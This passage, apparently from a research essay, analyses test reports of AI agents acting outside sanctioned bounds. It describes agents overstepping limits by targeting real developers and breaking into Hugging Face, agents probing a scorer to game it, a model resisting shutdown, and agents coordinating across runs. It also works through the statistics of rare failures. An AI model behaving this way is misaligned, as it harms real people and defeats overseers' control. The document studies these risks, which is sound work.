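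The intentional explanation is that the agents wanted to complete the challenge and saw access to outside systems and help from other people as means to it. One agent changed its approach and carried on after somebody objected, which looks more like pursuing a goal than repeating a habit. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds evidence from the agent's written reasoning. The agent thought its surroundings were more likely to be real than not, but it still seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the test.

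If so, it was pursuing its assigned goal based on a false belief. But an agent might also have acted this way if it knew the developers were real and didn't care, or if it was playing an attacker and treated everyone it met as a character. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI wasn't sure what the agent believed. AISI named three things that may have contributed: nobody had explicitly prohibited such actions, the models were persistent, and some tasks were nearly impossible.

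Researchers could vary these factors one at a time, in a closed copy of the internet where no real person can get hurt:

- They could add an explicit rule against acting on anything outside the test. If the actions stop, the agents had treated silence as permission. If they continue, the agents wanted to complete the challenge more than they wanted to follow the rule.
- They could make the challenge solvable by permitted means. An agent that breaks the rules only because it wants to succeed should have less reason to do so, and should stop once it has succeeded. A mere habit of persistence might continue after success.
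- They could tell the agents which people are outside the test. An agent that had confused them with characters should then leave them alone, unless it doesn't believe what it is told.

In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

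Studying the scorer fits Bostrom's list of instrumental goals quite well, because information is useful for nearly any goal. But we can't infer the agents' final goals from it. An agent that wants a high score by any means has a reason to study the scorer, but so does an agent that wants to do the task properly and can't tell what would count as success. Publishing the scoring rules in advance would help distinguish them, because the agent that was only unsure what to do would have no further reason to break in, while the agent that wanted a high score might use the rules to look for a shortcut.

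### Behavior that appears in only some runs

AISI's agents stayed within the test in 112 of 122 runs. Someone asked to predict the next run should therefore say that nothing will go wrong, and would be right about 92 percent of the time if it resembled the runs AISI had observed. Someone responsible for many runs should predict the opposite. If each run independently goes wrong with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs goes wrong is

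$1 - (1-p)^n$

At AISI's average rate, the chance that a system pursues a certain means at least once is 57 percent over ten runs and 99 percent over fifty. So the same evidence can support both the claim that the system doesn't usually pursue that means and the claim that it will almost certainly do so within fifty runs.

The 112 other runs are evidence about the agents' tendencies only if those agents also had something to gain from unsanctioned action. An agent has no reason to look outside the test if it finds an easy solution or doesn't notice that it can. A better measure would count only the runs in which unsanctioned action looked useful and the agent knew it was available. That rate might be much higher than 8 percent, which would matter if later models notice more opportunities.

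The variation between runs also doesn't show that the agents had no goal in the runs that went wrong. Under the measure that Hägele and colleagues used, an action that appears in one run out of twelve adds mostly to error-incoherence. But the agent may still be rational within that run, choosing its means well and changing them when they fail, and a single run may be enough to do damage.

Finding no cases in a small sample also doesn't rule out a rate that would matter at scale. After clearer instructions, o4-mini resisted shutdown in none of BlueDot's 100 runs. If its true rate were 3 percent, 100 runs would still show no resistance about one time in twenty. At that rate, a company that ran the model a million times would see it resist about 30,000 times. Testers need far more runs to show that a behavior is rare enough to ignore than to show that it is unusual.

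The formula also assumes that the next run will resemble the runs already observed, and the effect of wording makes this doubtful. Suppose that a model resists shutdown 2 percent of the time when instructions are clear and 90 percent of the time when they say nothing about it. If nine out of ten users give clear instructions, it will resist in

$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.108$

or about 11 percent of runs, and five out of six of these cases will come from the users who said nothing. An average rate measured in one company's tests may therefore be a poor guide to another company's risk. It is more useful to know which conditions raise the rate and how often they occur.

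Finally, runs may not be independent. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents had been exchanging messages, so these were not 700 separate decisions. In AISI's test, some agents left material in public that agents in later runs found and used. When one run can influence another, the chance that nothing goes wrong may be higher than the formula suggests, because failures cluster. But when something does go wrong, many agents may be pursuing the same means at once.
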